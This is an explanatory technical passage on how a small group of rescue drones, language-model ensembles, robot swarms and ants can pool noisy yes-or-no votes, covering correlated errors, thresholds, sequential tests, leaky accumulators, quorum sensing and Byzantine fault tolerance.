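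Each threshold is also now best for only a narrow range of cost ratios, so the coordinator has to know the costs more precisely. Among independent drones, each extra yes vote multiplied the evidence for a person by 12. Among correlated drones, an extra yes in the middle of the range of vote counts only about doubles it, because the other votes already provide most of the same information. At a cost ratio of ¼, for example, the best threshold is now two votes instead of four, and keeping it at four would raise the expected loss by 30%.

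### Li and Hai's measurements

Of the 28 models in Li and Hai's study, 20 were open-weight models, which anyone can download, from ten families, and eight were commercial models from eight providers. The models judged 400 claims, each against a piece of evidence, and 400 worked solutions to maths problems, half with a planted arithmetic error. They also reviewed 357 programs, 157 with a planted bug, and 400 answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. Each model approved or rejected every item four times, once with random variation switched off and three times with it on.

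Sampling one model three times produced almost no new information. The median latent correlation between samples from the same model was 1.00 (the mean was 0.84), and taking the majority of three samples reduced the loss by only 0.001 on average. Rozza and colleagues did gain from repeated sampling, but they used the samples to measure each model's uncertainty, which a plain majority vote discards.

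Open-weight models from different families had an average latent correlation of 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. Individual pairs varied widely, with 90% of the estimates between about 0.24 and 0.85. If each agent is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among an unlimited number of agents would have 21% of a single agent's error rate at the low end of that range and 90% at the high end. Commercial models may be more alike. Their average correlation on bad items in the misconception task was 0.78, though this average comes from only ten pairs. At that correlation, such a vote would get 17% of decisions wrong, according to the formula.

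Increasing group size from three members to 25 modestly reduced the average majority loss in fact checking, from 0.245 to 0.194, with similar reductions in code review and the misconception task. In maths, where many of the small models were close to guessing, the same increase raised the loss from 0.895 to 0.921.

In the study's main test, setting the threshold based on the members' error rates and how serious each kind of error is produced about four fifths of the improvement over majority voting. Adjusting for shared errors produced the rest. The first step helps more because majority voting ignores both error rates and seriousness. If the members approve nearly everything, for example, the group needs a high threshold whether or not they make the same mistakes, and a calculation that assumes independent errors will give one. Accounting for correlations can then improve the threshold,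 but it can't undo a shared mistake, because moving the threshold only changes how many private errors the group tolerates.

The two calculations chose different thresholds in 41% of cases, so correlation often changed the choice, but it didn't change the loss much. The gains came mainly from groups that contained different models, whose loss fell by 20% over both steps. In groups made of three samples from one model, it fell by only 2%.

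How much of the gain comes from each step depends on the group. For the seven correlated drones, averaged over the study's five cost ratios, majority rule has a loss of 47.6 on Li and Hai's scale. The threshold for independent drones reduces the loss to 42.4, and the correct threshold reduces it to 38.5, so the first step accounts for a little over half of the gain. These drones have well-balanced detectors, so majority rule is a better starting point for them than it was for many of the language models.

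Including correlation made more difference to forecasting. Li and Hai's predictions accounted for 97% of the variation in the groups' losses when correlation was included, compared with 84% when independence was assumed. A designer who ignores correlation may still choose a tolerable threshold but will expect the group to be much more reliable than it is.

The study has a narrow base. It tested one roster of models on four yes-or-no tasks, and its held-out items came from the same benchmarks as the items used for fitting. Correlations also can't be estimated for a model that almost always votes the same way, because there are too few exceptions to compare, so Li and Hai excluded pairs in which either model approved fewer than 5% or more than 95% of the good or the bad items. Even after these exclusions, 77% of the groups' correlation matrices were mathematically inconsistent and needed adjusting.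 The correlations describe these models only roughly, and the value of 0.6 is not a reliable figure to use in a design for drones.

### When every agent says yes

A unanimous yes can be weaker evidence than a split vote if the drones err together more often on empty spots than on occupied ones. If the drones are independent, a unanimous yes is the strongest evidence they can give. Suppose seven drones miss people independently, each because of its own viewing angle, but their false reports have a latent correlation of 0.6 because they all mistake the same chimneys for people. Six yes votes out of seven are then 8.0 times as likely over a person as over empty water, while seven are only 5.5 times as likely.

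This happens because independent drones rarely all find the same person. Each misses one in five, so all seven vote yes at only 21% of occupied spots, and a single no vote is normal when a person is there. A chimney that looks like a person tends to get a yes from every drone. With a cost ratio of 6, the best policy is to drop the raft on exactly six yes votes and hold it on seven. A k-of-n rule can't do that, because any threshold that accepts six also accepts seven. Li and Hai show that this reversal requires unequal correlations, and they note a similar effect in forensic identification.

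A unanimous panel of models can be wrong far more often than it would be if the models made independent mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than the rest, since the panel was wrong on 37% of the other items.

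*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) found agreement between models more dependable, partly because it counted only confident agreement. Three models read the same evidence and decided how 1,189 prediction-market questions had turned out. Their unanimous, high-confidence answers covered 47% of the questions and were right 97.9% of the time, while the best voting method was right on 83.4% of all questions. However, in a small exploratory sample of 46 science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found six that all four of its models answered wrongly, and the errors that models from two providers shared were mostly high-confidence ones.

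Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, argues that the one-factor model is too optimistic about such cases. All 67 language models in the study failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. The one-factor model, fitted to the correlations between pairs, predicted 2.1%. It treats difficulty as a smooth scale, so it assumes that a few language models will nearly always succeed, but some problems defeat them all. Data on pairs can't show how common these problems are, because two groups can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations but differ in how often all their members fail together. The gap between the predicted and actual rates is zero for two models and widens as the group grows, so it should be smaller for seven drones than for 67 models. A designer can avoid relying on the formula by counting how often all seven drones are wrong together in test flights.

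Whether models fail together also depends on the form of the question. When Chen's models chose among listed answers to 79 science questions, they never all got the same question wrong. When they had to write their own answers, there were ten questions that all of them got wrong. Multiple-choice benchmarks like Li and Hai's may therefore hide some joint failures.

### Whether mixing different models helps

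Designers often respond to shared errors by mixing models from different developers. Kohli measures what such a mix is worth with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between the members' errors, with each answer scored 1 if wrong and 0 if right. It is smaller than the latent correlation for the same group. For the drones, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a φ of about 0.37, close to the 0.39 that Kohli measured. Kohli's nine judges had 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 effective votes, and adding similar judges could never raise this above 2.6. The seven drones also have about 2.2 effective votes. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide between 4.0 and 5.8.

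Limiting Kohli's panel to the best judge from each of the seven families reduced its effective votes from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Other studies have also compared pairs of models within and across families. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) compared 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers to infer each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. The studies use different measures of correlation, so the figures in the table are best compared only within a row.

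| Measurement | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Hai, bad items | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true and false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Li and Hai's reversed result probably reflects which models happened to be in each group, since the difference became indistinguishable from zero once they adjusted for ability and task. The other rows show an advantage for mixing, but mostly a small one.

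Even the largest reduction in the table achieved little. Gorbett and colleagues found that two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the order was reversed, at 8.4% and 8.9%. Their formula for two agents with false-positive rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ explains why:

both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + φ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

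The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and only the second depends on the correlation. Two ordinary drones that each give false reports at 25% of empty spots, with φ = 0.36, would both report a person at 13.0% of empty spots. Replacing one with a different kind of drone might reduce φ to 0.26, but if the new drone gives false reports at 35% of empty spots, the overlap rises to 14.1% despite the lower correlation.

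Mixing different models does better when the alternative is more copies of one model. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two diverse agents matched or outperformed 16 identical ones across seven benchmarks, using small models with seven or eight billion parameters. Chen compared three different models of similar quality with three samples from the best single model. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the samples, and the mixed group was more accurate by an average of 2.7 percentage points. But when Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models of unequal quality, a majority vote did worse than the trio's best member, by an average of 2 points on easier questions and 10 on harder ones, because the weaker models outvoted the strong one.

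The best single model is hard to beat, as it was for the weighted panels. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. Kohli's panel beat its best judge by 0.2 points on one dataset and lost by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. Kota's three models together beat the best of them by one point. These comparisons somewhat favor the single model, because the researchers picked it after seeing the results.

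Having the models reason before they vote has produced conflicting results. In Kohli's panel, written reasoning raised φ from 0.39 to 0.46. Li and Hai found that when open-weight models reasoned first, their latent correlations were 0.19 lower in fact checking and 0.11 lower in the misconception task. They found no clear change among the commercial models.

A more promising approach is to measure how differently models behave and choose members on that basis. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected 38 models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how well each two models' replies compressed together, because replies with a similar structure compress well as a pair. After removing the effects of length and character frequencies, they used this measure to pick the most diverse groups of five.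 Under majority rule, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. They also gave slightly more correct answers.

The benefit depended on the threshold. When at least four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups left more questions unanswered and were no more accurate on the ones they answered. A diverse group of drones with a high threshold could likewise fly on past more people, because its members agree less often.

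## Accumulating signals over time until the group acts

The rules so far use a single round of votes. If those votes are inconclusive, the drones can look again. This lets them decide quickly at easy spots and spend more time on hard ones, but nobody knows in advance how long a decision will take. The first calculations below assume that errors are independent across looks as well as across drones.

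### Wald's sequential test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes the standard example, a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Factories were the first to use it, for quality control. For the raft, the tally starts at zero and each vote adds its log-likelihood weight, +1.16 for a yes and −1.32 for a no. After every vote, the drones compare the tally with two bounds. They drop the raft if the tally reaches the upper bound, fly on if it reaches the lower bound, and otherwise take another look.

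The bounds follow from the error rates that the designer will accept:

- upper bound = ln((1 − β) ÷ α)
- lower bound = ln(β ÷ (1 − α))

Here α is the acceptable share of empty spots where the drones waste the raft, and β is the acceptable share of people they miss. If both are 1%, the bounds are +4.6 and −4.6. If a spot starts out as likely to be occupied as empty, a tally of 4.6 means the odds that someone is there are 99 to 1, or 99%.

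Over a person, a vote adds 0.8 × 1.16 − 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.67 on average, so the tally needs about seven votes to reach 4.6. The exact average is 7.6, because the tally moves in jumps and usually lands a little past the bound. The number of votes needed varies a lot from one decision to the next. Four yes votes in a row are enough, and the drones get them at 41% of occupied spots. At 38% of occupied spots, seven votes are not enough to reach a bound, and some of the drones have to look again.

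| Confidence required, from even odds | Bounds | Average votes when a person is there | People missed | Raft wasted at empty spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | ±2.2 | 3.4 | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| 99% | ±4.6 | 7.6 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | ±6.9 | 11.3 | 0.06% | 0.06% |

Raising the bound makes the group's decisions more accurate but slower. Each row of the table has about a tenth of the errors of the row above and takes about four more votes. The first four extra votes save between five and six more people in every hundred, while the next four save about one more in every 200.

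A team that always took the same number of votes would need 18 to match both error rates in the middle row. The sequential test needs fewer than half as many, because it stops collecting votes at a spot once the answer is clear. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

Even odds are a generous starting point for the raft. If four out of five spots are empty, the tally in effect starts at −1.39, and when a person is there, it takes about ten votes on average to reach 99% confidence. The cost ratio is also no longer enough to choose the bounds, because it leaves out the harm from waiting for another look, which is small for someone sitting on a roof and large for someone in the water.

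### When the evidence is weaker than it looks

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) uses Wald's test to decide when a debate between language models should end. Three models answer a question and criticise one another's answers. After each round, a judge model scores how closely they agree, and the test adds up the scores as evidence for or against stopping.

On 200 school maths problems, the debates ended after 1.01 rounds on average and used about 4 model calls per problem, compared with 15 for debates fixed at five rounds. Accuracy was 97.0%, compared with 99.0% for the fixed debates. On 200 multiple-choice exam questions, the judge gave much the same scores whether the models had agreed on a right answer or a wrong one. The tally therefore didn't drift consistently in either direction, and 99.5% of the debates ran to the limit of eight rounds. They used about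 twice as many model calls as the fixed debates and were no more accurate.

Morandi treats the second result, in which the test stalled on a worthless signal, as a useful warning, but the test stalled only because Morandi had already measured the judge's scores on similar questions. Suppose the drones fly into thick smoke that hides people from every thermal camera. If they keep using the error rates from clear weather, each "no" still counts as −1.32. After four in a row, the drones wrongly calculate a 99% probability that the spot is empty and fly on.

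Morandi also simulated scores that depend on the previous round's score. With a target of 5% for each type of error, independent scores gave error rates of 1.5% and 1.7%, and a correlation of 0.6 between successive rounds raised them to 6.5% and 7.2%. That is a mild case because the correlation fades over several rounds, whereas smoke that stays all afternoon affects every look in the same way. For drones with a latent correlation of 0.6, the majority was wrong at about 14% of occupied spots even with an unlimited number of votes. At those spots, more looks would usually carry the tally past the wrong bound.

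### First to lead by *k* votes

Wald's test becomes very simple if every vote is right with the same probability *p*, whether or not a person is there. A yes and a no then have equal and opposite weights, so only the lead matters, and the group stops once one answer is *k* votes ahead. The probability that the right answer wins is

pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each vote is right with probability *p* = 0.8, a group that acts once one option leads by three votes chooses correctly 98.5% of the time and needs 4.8 votes on average. Waiting for a lead of five raises its accuracy to 99.9% but takes 8.3 votes on average.

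*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this rule to get a small language model through the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Earlier experiments had asked a single model for the whole sequence of moves, and success fell to zero beyond five or six disks.

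Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of the model gpt-4.1-mini. The prompt contained a general strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system sampled answers to each step until one led every other by *k* = 3 votes, then passed the winning position to the next step. It discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments), because long answers were wrong much more often. The system finished the puzzle without an error.

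The formula shows why such a small lead was enough. A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong would make about 1,000 mistakes without voting. A lead of two gives it a 35% chance of finishing without a mistake, and a lead of three gives it a 99.9% chance. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger *k*.

These figures depend on the right answer coming up more than half of the time at every step, having only one serious rival, and mistakes being independent between samples. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, two separate runs never failed on the same step. In the full run, however, when the system accepted long or repaired answers, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict. Discarding those answers removed many of the shared mistakes, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

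The task also suited the method unusually well. Every step had one correct answer, the prompt supplied the strategy, and the researchers could measure the error rate beforehand because they knew the solution. None of this is guaranteed for the drones. If a warm chimney produces a yes on most looks at a roof, *p* is below one half there, and requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

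### Stopping without known error rates

Under the lead-by-*k* rule, a result of 103 to 100 is exactly as convincing as 3 to 0. This is correct if each vote is right 80% of the time. But votes that accurate would almost never split 103 to 100, so anyone who saw that result should doubt that the accuracy is 80%.

Several rules for language models therefore require more evidence as votes accumulate. One of those compared in *BARS* (2026) stops only when the leading answer's margin exceeds a limit that grows with the square root of the number of votes. Another stops once the last few answers match. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) combined the model's confidence in each answer into a running probability and stopped when one answer's probability was high enough. Over five reasoning benchmarks, this cut the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7, with accuracy within 0.4 percentage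 points of a full vote.

A group that checks its tally after every vote also needs a stricter rule than one that checks once. If the drones count seven votes and then follow the majority, they waste the raft at 7.1% of empty spots. If they dropped it the first time yes votes outnumbered no votes, they would eventually waste it at a third of empty spots, because each extra check is another chance for mistaken yes votes to be ahead. Wald's bounds account for repeated checking, but only if the error rates are known.

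*CITE* (2026) gives a test for language models, and the test's error rate holds no matter when the user decides to stop. The test shows only that an answer is the one the model gives most often, and that answer can still be wrong.

### Supporters who recruit supporters

Wald's test needs someone to compare the evidence for both answers. Ants and bees choose nests without this comparison, and the urn model of Golman and colleagues shows how they might do it. Suppose the drones have one raft and two roofs to choose between. Each ball in the urn represents a drone and has the colour of the roof that drone favours. The better the roof, the more balls of its colour each draw adds. The group chooses the roof whose colour reaches the threshold first.

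For example, suppose the urn starts with one ball for each roof. Drawing the better roof's ball adds two more of its colour, and drawing the worse roof's ball adds one. With a threshold of three balls, the worse roof wins a third of the time, because it wins only if its colour comes up in both of the first two draws. It wins 29% of the time with a threshold of five, and about 8% with a threshold of 100. Without a threshold, nearly all the balls would eventually have the better roof's colour.

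So a higher threshold again makes decisions more accurate but slower. However, an early lead gained by chance is harder to reverse than in Wald's test, and quadrupling a high threshold only halves the error rate. A large colony can still use a high threshold because its recruits also recruit others, so support grows faster and faster. Seven drones would have to use a low threshold, which makes errors more likely. Golman and colleagues accept that a process without this recruitment feedback is more efficient for choosing between two options, provided that the agents can compare them.

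Adding options makes the urn's decision slightly faster but less accurate, since each poor option is another chance for a wrong colour to reach the threshold first. The process also favours safe options. In one case that Golman and colleagues solved exactly, the safe option always gains one supporter per draw, while the risky one usually gains none but occasionally gains many, with the same average. If the risky option gains ten supporters one time in ten and the threshold is 11, the safe option wins 75% of the time. The safe option usually wins because its small, regular gains reinforce themselves, even though no individual in the model avoids risk.

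The trade-off between speed and accuracy applies when the threshold is the only thing that changes. In *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds*, sending out more scouts at the start made a simulated colony of 100 ants faster and more accurate in some settings. In others, including some with a low quorum, it made the colony faster but less accurate.

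### A tally that forgets

Wald's test assumes that the true answer stays the same, but people swim, drift and climb onto roofs. If the drones ignored the lower bound and kept adding votes, the tally would be about −70 after 100 looks at empty water. If someone then reached the spot, the drones would need more than 100 further looks before they dropped the raft.

The remedy is to give older evidence less weight. *Rats adopt the optimal timescale for evidence integration in a dynamic environment* explains that this is best when the environment changes, while weighing all evidence equally is best when it is stable. In *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015) derived the rate of discounting from how often the observer expects the environment to change.

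Robots can also discard old observations before they vote. *Bayesian Decentralized Decision-making for Multi-Robot Systems* (Aguirre, Bingöl and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 robots that had to agree which of two areas was less dangerous. Each robot timed the gaps between hazardous events and used its last ten observations to calculate a range of plausible values for each area. It stayed undecided until the two ranges separated, and it withdrew its opinion if they overlapped again. Withdrawing an opinion is useful while the group is still deliberating, but it would come too late after an action such as launching a raft.

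The simplest tally that forgets is the leaky accumulator:

w(t + 1) = (1 − leak) × w(t) + a × d(t)

Here w(t) is the tally at step *t*. At each step, one drone looks at the spot, and d(t) is 1 if it detects a person and 0 otherwise. The *gain*, *a*, is how much one detection adds to the tally, and the *leak* is the share of the tally that disappears at each step. A preprint from August 2026 proposes a rule of this form for drone swarms, with a threshold of 10, but reports no field test. It recommends that a human confirm critical decisions.

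With a gain of 1, a leak of 0.05 and a threshold of 10, the tally stops growing when the leak removes as much as new detections add. It levels off near 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16 over a person and near 0.25 ÷ 0.05 = 5 over empty water. If the tally starts at zero and a person is there, its average after *t* steps is 16 × (1 − 0.95ᵗ). This average passes 10 after about 19 steps.

This is much slower than the 7.6 votes of Wald's test at 99% confidence. In return, the drones can watch a spot indefinitely without knowing when a person might appear. If someone reaches a spot the drones have watched for a long time, the average tally climbs from 5 rather than zero and passes 10 after about 12 steps. If that person stays a while and then drifts away, the tally remains above 10 for about another 15 steps.

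Factories have long used the same rule to detect when a machine goes out of adjustment. In *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, Lucas and Saccucci (1990) calculated how long such a rule takes to raise an alarm. They compared a rule with a leak of 0.05 to a chart without memory, which judges each measurement alone, and set both to give one false alarm per 500 measurements on average. When the process shifted by one standard deviation, the leaky rule took 11.4 measurements to detect it and the chart without memory took 54.6. For a shift of five standard deviations, the leaky rule took 2.2 measurements and the other chart took 1.0. Memory therefore helps most with faint signals and is of little use when the signal is strong, as when a drone films a waving arm.

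### What a threshold of 10 means

The effect of a threshold of 10 depends on the gain and the leak. If the leak is 0.1 instead of 0.05, the tally over a person settles at 8, and the drones will usually leave the person behind. If the leak is 0.02, the tally over empty water settles at 12.5, and the drones waste the raft after about 80 steps. Doubling the gain at the original leak raises the average tally over empty water to the threshold.

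A designer can avoid this confusion by converting the threshold into a rate:

required detection rate = threshold × leak ÷ gain

In the example this is 10 × 0.05 ÷ 1 = 0.5, so the group acts when the drones report a person in about half of their recent looks. As with the quorum for a single count, this rate must lie between the drones' detection rates over empty water (0.25) and over a person (0.8).

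The conversion also shows a problem with missing drones. Suppose seven drones take turns, one per step, and three of them crash. If their turns still count as steps but add nothing, the tally over a person settles at 16 × 4 ÷ 7 = 9.1, just below the threshold, because the rule treats a missed turn as a look that found nobody. A safer design would update the tally only when a drone has looked.

People seem to adjust both the leak and the threshold when they watch for faint signals. Ruesseler, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying decision-making in dynamic, continuously evolving environments*, asked 24 people to watch a cloud of moving dots and press a button when the dots began to drift steadily left or right. The researchers also simulated a leaky accumulator on the same task. A lower threshold could offset a faster leak, so many pairs of settings scored well. The accumulator needed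 a slower leak when signals were longer and a higher threshold when they were rarer. By the same reasoning, drones looking for people on roofs should use a slower leak than drones looking for swimmers, and a higher threshold where survivors are rare.

### Repeated looks and patient chance

The leaky accumulator counts detections regardless of which drone made them. Suppose one drone hovers over a warm chimney that its detector mistakes for a person in every frame. The tally would pass 10 after 14 steps, sooner than it would on average for a real person, because the drones miss a real person in one look out of five. Wald's test fails in the same way, because it would count four frames from that drone as four independent yes votes and reach 99% confidence.

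Lucas and Saccucci describe a similar problem in chemical plants, where taking several samples at once averages out short-term variation but leaves the slower variation between batches. More frames from one drone will average out flicker in the image, but the chimney will look just as hot in all of them. Sofge and Lawless avoided this problem in their simulation by letting each robot add only one hit to each mine. The drones could follow the same rule, or they could count a second look only if it comes from a new angle or after enough time for conditions to change. Either way, the tally has to record who voted and when, not just a running total.

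Even when looks are independent, drones that watch empty water for long enough will trigger falsely. Chance detections make the tally fluctuate around 5, and eventually a run of them will push it over the threshold. The table shows how the threshold affects these false triggers, with the same gain and leak as before.

| Threshold | Steps until the average tally passes it when a person is there | Average steps until chance alone carries an idle tally over it |
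|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 14 | a few hundred |
| 10 | about 19 | several thousand |
| 12 | about 27 | more than half a million |

Lowering the threshold from 10 to 8 shortens the time to trigger over a person by about five steps but makes false triggers more than ten times as frequent. Raising it to 12 adds eight steps and nearly eliminates false triggers. A threshold above 16 would be a mistake, because the tally over a person would reach it only by chance.

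The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of spots the drones watch. If they keep tallies for a hundred empty spots, one of those tallies will cross 10 within the first hundred steps or so, instead of several thousand. Lucas and Saccucci also found that, after the first few measurements, a false alarm is about equally likely at every step, so a long quiet period doesn't mean that one is due or that the team has become safer. The designer has to choose the threshold for the whole mission, based on the number of spots, the hours of flying and the quality of the detector. In Wald's test, the lower bound limits this risk because the drones leave an empty spot after 7.5 votes on average, which gives wrong votes little time to add up.

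## How members learn that the threshold has been reached

The calculations so far apply to a group that shares one correct tally. A ground station can keep such a tally if every vote reaches it. Without a central counter, each drone can count only the votes that reach it, so one drone may count enough votes to act while another counts too few.

### Estimating the tally from a sample

The usual method resembles an opinion poll. Each robot broadcasts its vote at intervals and stores the votes it receives in a *buffer*, a list with a fixed number of places. Once the buffer is full, each new vote replaces an old one. After every message, the robot calculates the share of stored votes in favour and detects a quorum if that share reaches the threshold. In Parker's example, the buffer holds five votes, so a robot whose last five messages were three yeses and two noes estimates support at 60%.

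Five messages are a small sample, so a drone can detect a false quorum. Suppose three of the seven drones have voted yes, one short of a majority, and each message comes from a random teammate. If a drone voted yes, two of its six teammates did too, so on average a third of the messages it receives are yes votes. By the k-of-n formula, at least three of its last five messages are yes votes 21% of the time. A drone that voted no has three teammates who voted yes, so it detects a false quorum half of the time. If the buffers are independent, the probability that at least one drone detects a false quorum at a given moment is 97%.

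This probability matters because, in Parker's design, the first robot to detect a quorum starts the action for everyone. Only supporters of the action test for a quorum, which cuts the chance of a false detection in the example to 51%. Parker also recommends a longer buffer and a stricter test than the quorum. To detect 50% support, for instance, a robot might require 80% of its last 15 messages to be in favour. The chance of a false detection then drops to about 0.1%, but the drones are slow to notice a real majority. Each supporter passes the test only 1.8% of the time when there are exactly four yes votes, rising to 77% when there are six.

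Seven drones can avoid most of this trouble by including the sender's number in every message. Each drone then needs to store only seven votes, one per drone, and replaces a drone's old vote when a newer one arrives. Parker thinks a team of only a few robots would probably do better with central or hierarchical control. Sampling is more useful in large swarms of very simple robots, which have little memory for tracking one another.

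### Counting the same neighbour twice

If messages are anonymous, a robot can't distinguish one neighbour repeating itself from several neighbours agreeing. Oddi and colleagues measured this effect in simulated swarms of Kilobots, small robots that move at up to 1 cm per second and send up to two messages per second over a range of 10 cm. They tested swarms of 25 in arenas of 0.25 and 1 square metre, and swarms of 100 in the larger arena. Each robot kept the same vote throughout, so its only task was to work out whether support had reached the threshold. Support ranged from 52% to 100% and the threshold from 50% to 100%. Each robot's message buffer had one place for every other robot in the swarm, and a robot needed at least five messages to detect a quorum.

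A rough calculation shows why double counting is a problem. In the small arena, a robot has about three others within range. Each sends two messages per second, so together they fill the robot's 24-message buffer in about four seconds, while the robot moves at most 4 cm. The buffer then contains each neighbour's vote about eight times.

The study compared three ways to manage the buffer:

| Buffer rule | Speed | Accuracy | Errors when support is close to the threshold |
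|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest message | Fastest | Poor | Frequent |
| Give each message a random lifetime and drop the one with the least time left | Slower | Better | Frequent |
| Also leave the *k* messages closest to expiry out of the calculation | Similar to random lifetimes alone | Similar to random lifetimes alone | Fewer if *k* = 1, but they last longer |

Oddi and colleagues counted a quorum as detected when at least 80% of the robots recognised it. When robots dropped the oldest message, the swarm often needed far more supporters than the threshold required. But when support was above 90%, it sometimes detected quorums that didn't exist. Small samples can explain both errors. If 65% of robots are in favour and each robot hears only three neighbours, at least two are supporters 72% of the time, so fewer than the required 80% of robots would recognise that support is above 60%.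 If 92% are in favour, all three are supporters 78% of the time, so most robots would report unanimity.

Random message lifetimes help because some older messages from other parts of the arena survive, but they also slow the robots' updates. Arena size mattered more than density. A hundred robots in the large arena heard mostly from robots nearby, whereas 25 robots at the same density in the small arena mixed well and detected quorums fastest.

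Leaving out one message made the estimates steadier, but leaving out too many discarded useful votes along with the duplicates. Oddi and colleagues recommend the steadier version for irreversible actions in search and rescue, where a brief false detection can be harmful. But they measured how often robots were wrong on average, and the raft falls the first time its carrier is wrong, so a designer would also need to know how long the carrier usually goes without a false detection.

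Estimates can be accurate even when agents meet each other repeatedly. *Ant-Inspired Density Estimation via Random Walks* (Musco, Su and Lynch, 2016) analyses anonymous agents that walk randomly on a grid and estimate how crowded it is by counting how often they meet. Two agents that have just met are likely to meet again soon, but the chance that they share a square *m* steps later falls roughly as 1 ÷ (*m* + 1). The agents' estimates are therefore almost as accurate as estimates from independent samples. The proof assumes that the agents start at random places across the whole grid, which isn't true of drones that have gathered around a promising roof.

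### How ants detect a quorum

Ants of the species *Temnothorax albipennis* use encounters in this way when they choose a nest. At first, scouts lead nest mates to a new site one at a time. Once enough ants are there, the scouts start carrying the others, which is three times faster than leading them, according to *Migration control*.

In *Quorum sensing by encounter rates in the ant Temnothorax albipennis* (Pratt, 2005), scouts that could not touch their nest mates in a crowded nest behaved as though it were empty. In a smaller nest, where ants met more often, scouts switched to carrying nest mates at a lower population but at the same encounter rate. They seemed to need about two minutes to detect a quorum, and they stopped checking for one after the switch.

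The ants respond to crowding rather than to their number. Drones that counted yes messages per minute would have the same bias and need fewer supporters to reach the threshold when they flew close together.

### When only some members detect the quorum

Oddi and colleagues warn that a swarm may split if only some of its robots detect the quorum, because those robots begin the new task while the rest continue the old one. In the raft example, four drones might count four yes votes and leave for the next spot as if the carrier had dropped the raft. If the carrier counted only three, it also flies on, and the person gets no raft even though four drones have recorded a rescue.

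Simulations can hide this problem. In *Improving collective decision accuracy via time-varying cross-inhibition* (Talamali, Marshall and colleagues), 200 simulated robots choose among several sites. A run ends once 80% of them favour the same site, even if no robot has detected that quorum.

In Parker's solution, the first robot to detect a quorum tells the teammates it meets, and they tell others. The news spreads quickly even through a large swarm, but it may not reach every robot. Ants get a similar effect by carrying nest mates to the new site, because each arrival makes the site more crowded and so helps other scouts detect the quorum.

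This method prevents most splits but also spreads false detections. Parker therefore suggests a second quorum test, in which a robot that has detected a quorum waits until enough teammates have detected it too. Honeybees do something similar, since a single bee can't rouse a resting swarm. The carrier could wait for several other drones to report that they had counted four yes votes.

### Faulty and dishonest members

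A damaged or hacked drone might tell one teammate that it voted yes and another that it voted no. Computer scientists call such arbitrary behaviour a *Byzantine fault*, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. In the paper, generals must agree by messenger on whether to attack or retreat, although some of them may be traitors.

Three members can't guarantee agreement if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the carrier tells drone A that the decision is "drop", but drone B reports that the carrier told it "fly on". Either the carrier or B is lying, and A can't tell which. Each drone has to follow the carrier in case the other drone is lying. If the carrier is the liar, the two honest drones then act on different decisions.

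For larger groups, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) explains how many members are needed when up to *f* of *n* members are faulty and messages may arrive late.

1. Faulty members may never reply, so the group has to be able to decide after *n* − *f* replies.
2. The *f* missing members may be honest but slow, so *f* of the replies may come from faulty members.
3. This leaves *n* − 2*f* honest replies, which have to outnumber the *f* faulty ones. So *n* − 2*f* > *f*, and *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1.

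In a group of exactly 3*f* + 1 members, the quorum for confirming a decision is *n* − *f* = 2*f* + 1. Any two quorums have at least 2 × (2*f* + 1) − (3*f* + 1) = *f* + 1 members in common, so at least one of the shared members is honest. An honest member confirms only one version of a decision, so two conflicting versions can't both reach the quorum.

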